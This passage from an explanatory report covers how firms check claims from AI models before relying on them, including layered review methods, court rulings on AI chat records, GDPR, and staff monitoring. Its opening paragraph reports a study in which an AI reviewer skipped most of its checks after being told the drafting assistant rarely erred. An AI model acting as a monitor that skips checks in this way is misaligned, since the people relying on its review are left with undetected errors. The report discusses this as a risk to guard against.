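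Another risk of using a second AI system as the reviewer is that it may skip checks if told the assistant rarely makes mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment in which an AI reviewer was told that a drafter's error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, but it always looked something up when told the true rate. The study covered one model, with the costs of checking written into its prompt. Even so, a firm should be wary of telling its checking software how reliable the assistant is.

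In a drug factory's laboratory, software may check the data first, but a person must do the final review. R&D World reports that commenters asked FDA to accept automated checks of laboratory data, as it had in manufacturing. FDA declined, reasoning that one person already oversees the machine that runs the test and a second must still review the records.

### The methods together

The methods work best together. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 claims that staff rely on each day could change a decision, and a person spends six minutes checking each one. Software checks another 1,800, and people spend two minutes on each of the 366 it would flag at GauntletScore's rates. People also check a random 150 of the remaining 3,600.

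| Approach | Claims that people check each day | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 60,000 | 2,000 | Takes more time than the staff have |
| Automatic check first | 12,200 | 407 | Passes about 550 false claims |
| Check only at reliance | 6,000 | 200 | Misses informal reliance |
| Sample for the error rate | 300 | 10 | Can't show which claims are wrong |
| Reliance, tiers and automatic checks | 1,116 | 77 | Leaves most errors in the lowest tier |

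The combination takes about 23 minutes per employee per day, or 5% of working time. If 4% of the 6,000 claims are false, 144 of the 240 false ones are in the lowest tier, and the sample would miss about 138 of those. The firm has to be willing to defend leaving those errors undetected to an inspector. These numbers are invented, and a firm whose staff rely on half of their answers would need five times as long.

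A sensible firm would begin with one type of document and take its own measurements. Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with a single high-value workflow and setting targets for how many claims the system covers and how quickly it covers them.

### What a court could see

Lawyers will naturally worry that the entry "current surplus unchecked" will turn up in a lawsuit, and it probably would. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents that Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had created with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Heppner had used Claude to outline a possible defence and then shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, kept the documents from the prosecution.

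The judge gave several reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on what users typed and disclose it to others, so Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the work. The judge wrote that if they had directed it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

A business contract with stricter privacy terms would address only the confidentiality problem. The analyst's record would still be an ordinary business document, made to vet a broker and not to get legal advice. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* describes two courts that were more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, they treated AI tools as instruments, so using one did not automatically waive work product protection. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, the judge in *Warner* regarded a litigant's chats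 about her own lawsuit as her thought process. But these rulings concern material for litigation, so they don't cover a firm's daily memos.

Keeping no record has risks too. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a November 2026 ruling in a suit over a fuel terminal in New Haven. An environmental group's expert witness had used GPT-4o to filter documents. The judge held that the prompts used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions, so the group had to disclose them by 18 December, but nobody had kept a complete set. The ruling concerns expert witnesses, not brokerages, but it shows that a court may demand prompts whether or not someone saved them. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and American federal courts can penalise it for losing electronic records.

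A firm that intends to note gaps and ignore them is therefore better off without the record, but if a firm acts on the gaps, the entries are evidence of care. Staff should write facts, such as "newer figures not received", and leave opinions about liability to the lawyers.

### Personal data and monitoring of staff

The claims in the memo are about a company, but a claim about a mortgage applicant's income is personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), firms may process only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. The possibility that prompts will be useful one day is a poor reason under that law to keep all of them for ten years.

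Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible, and redacting the rest. This suits a log of requests better than a record of claims, because an inspector can't judge how a claim was checked if its text is gone. A bank could instead keep the claim and a reference to the payslip, without storing a second copy of the payslip. It could delete entries from the lowest tier early and keep the others for as long as the law requires it to keep the loan file. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that EU or national law requires the firm to keep. A suitably designed hash chain still works after entries are deleted. The record may also help applicants, who can ask for their data and correct an income that the software got wrong.

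The checker's name is also personal data, and the firm can't leave it out because several of the rules require a named person. A year of entries would show how many claims each analyst checked, how fast, and how often a colleague corrected them. Many countries restrict this kind of monitoring. In Germany, a works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his messages, partly because the courts had not established whether he knew beforehand how far the monitoring went. New York State requires private employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a bank that used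 an AI tool to rank its analysts from their verification records could unintentionally acquire a high-risk system.

Most of the intrusive data isn't worth collecting. Time on a page, for instance, is a poor measure of the quality of a check. A firm can record the check and its result without recording keystrokes or screenshots. It can also measure catch rates for teams instead of individuals, and tell staff what it collects. Ojewale and colleagues also want firms to log who reads the logs, which would let an employee find out whether a manager had been looking through them.

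### Box-ticking and unapproved tools

A form with ten fields tempts people to fill it in without doing the work. Under FINRA's supervision rule, merely opening a message doesn't count as a review, but an inspector can rarely prove what someone read. The better defence is to make an honest check easier than a false entry. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were clearer. Software can fill in most of the fields and open the filing at the right page, so the analyst only has to enter what they compared and what they found.

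The form should also accept "unchecked". If an analyst with five minutes left can't submit the memo without ticking "verified" beside all 15 claims, they will tick all 15, whether or not they have checked them. The firm can then plant errors to test whether analysts checked the claims they still mark "verified".

Too much recording may drive staff to assistants that the firm can't see. The closest evidence comes from the off-channel messaging cases. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious firms limit business use to approved platforms that keep prompts and replies. The *Heppner* ruling gives staff a self-interested reason to comply, since a prosecutor may be able to obtain what they type into a consumer account.

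Checking claims when someone is about to rely on them reduces the temptation, because staff can explore and draft without filling in anything. It also works on text from any source. If the analyst had written the memo with a chatbot on a personal phone, the origin field would be wrong or empty, but the supervisor's software would still list three claims, and someone would still have to open the rule before the firm signed.
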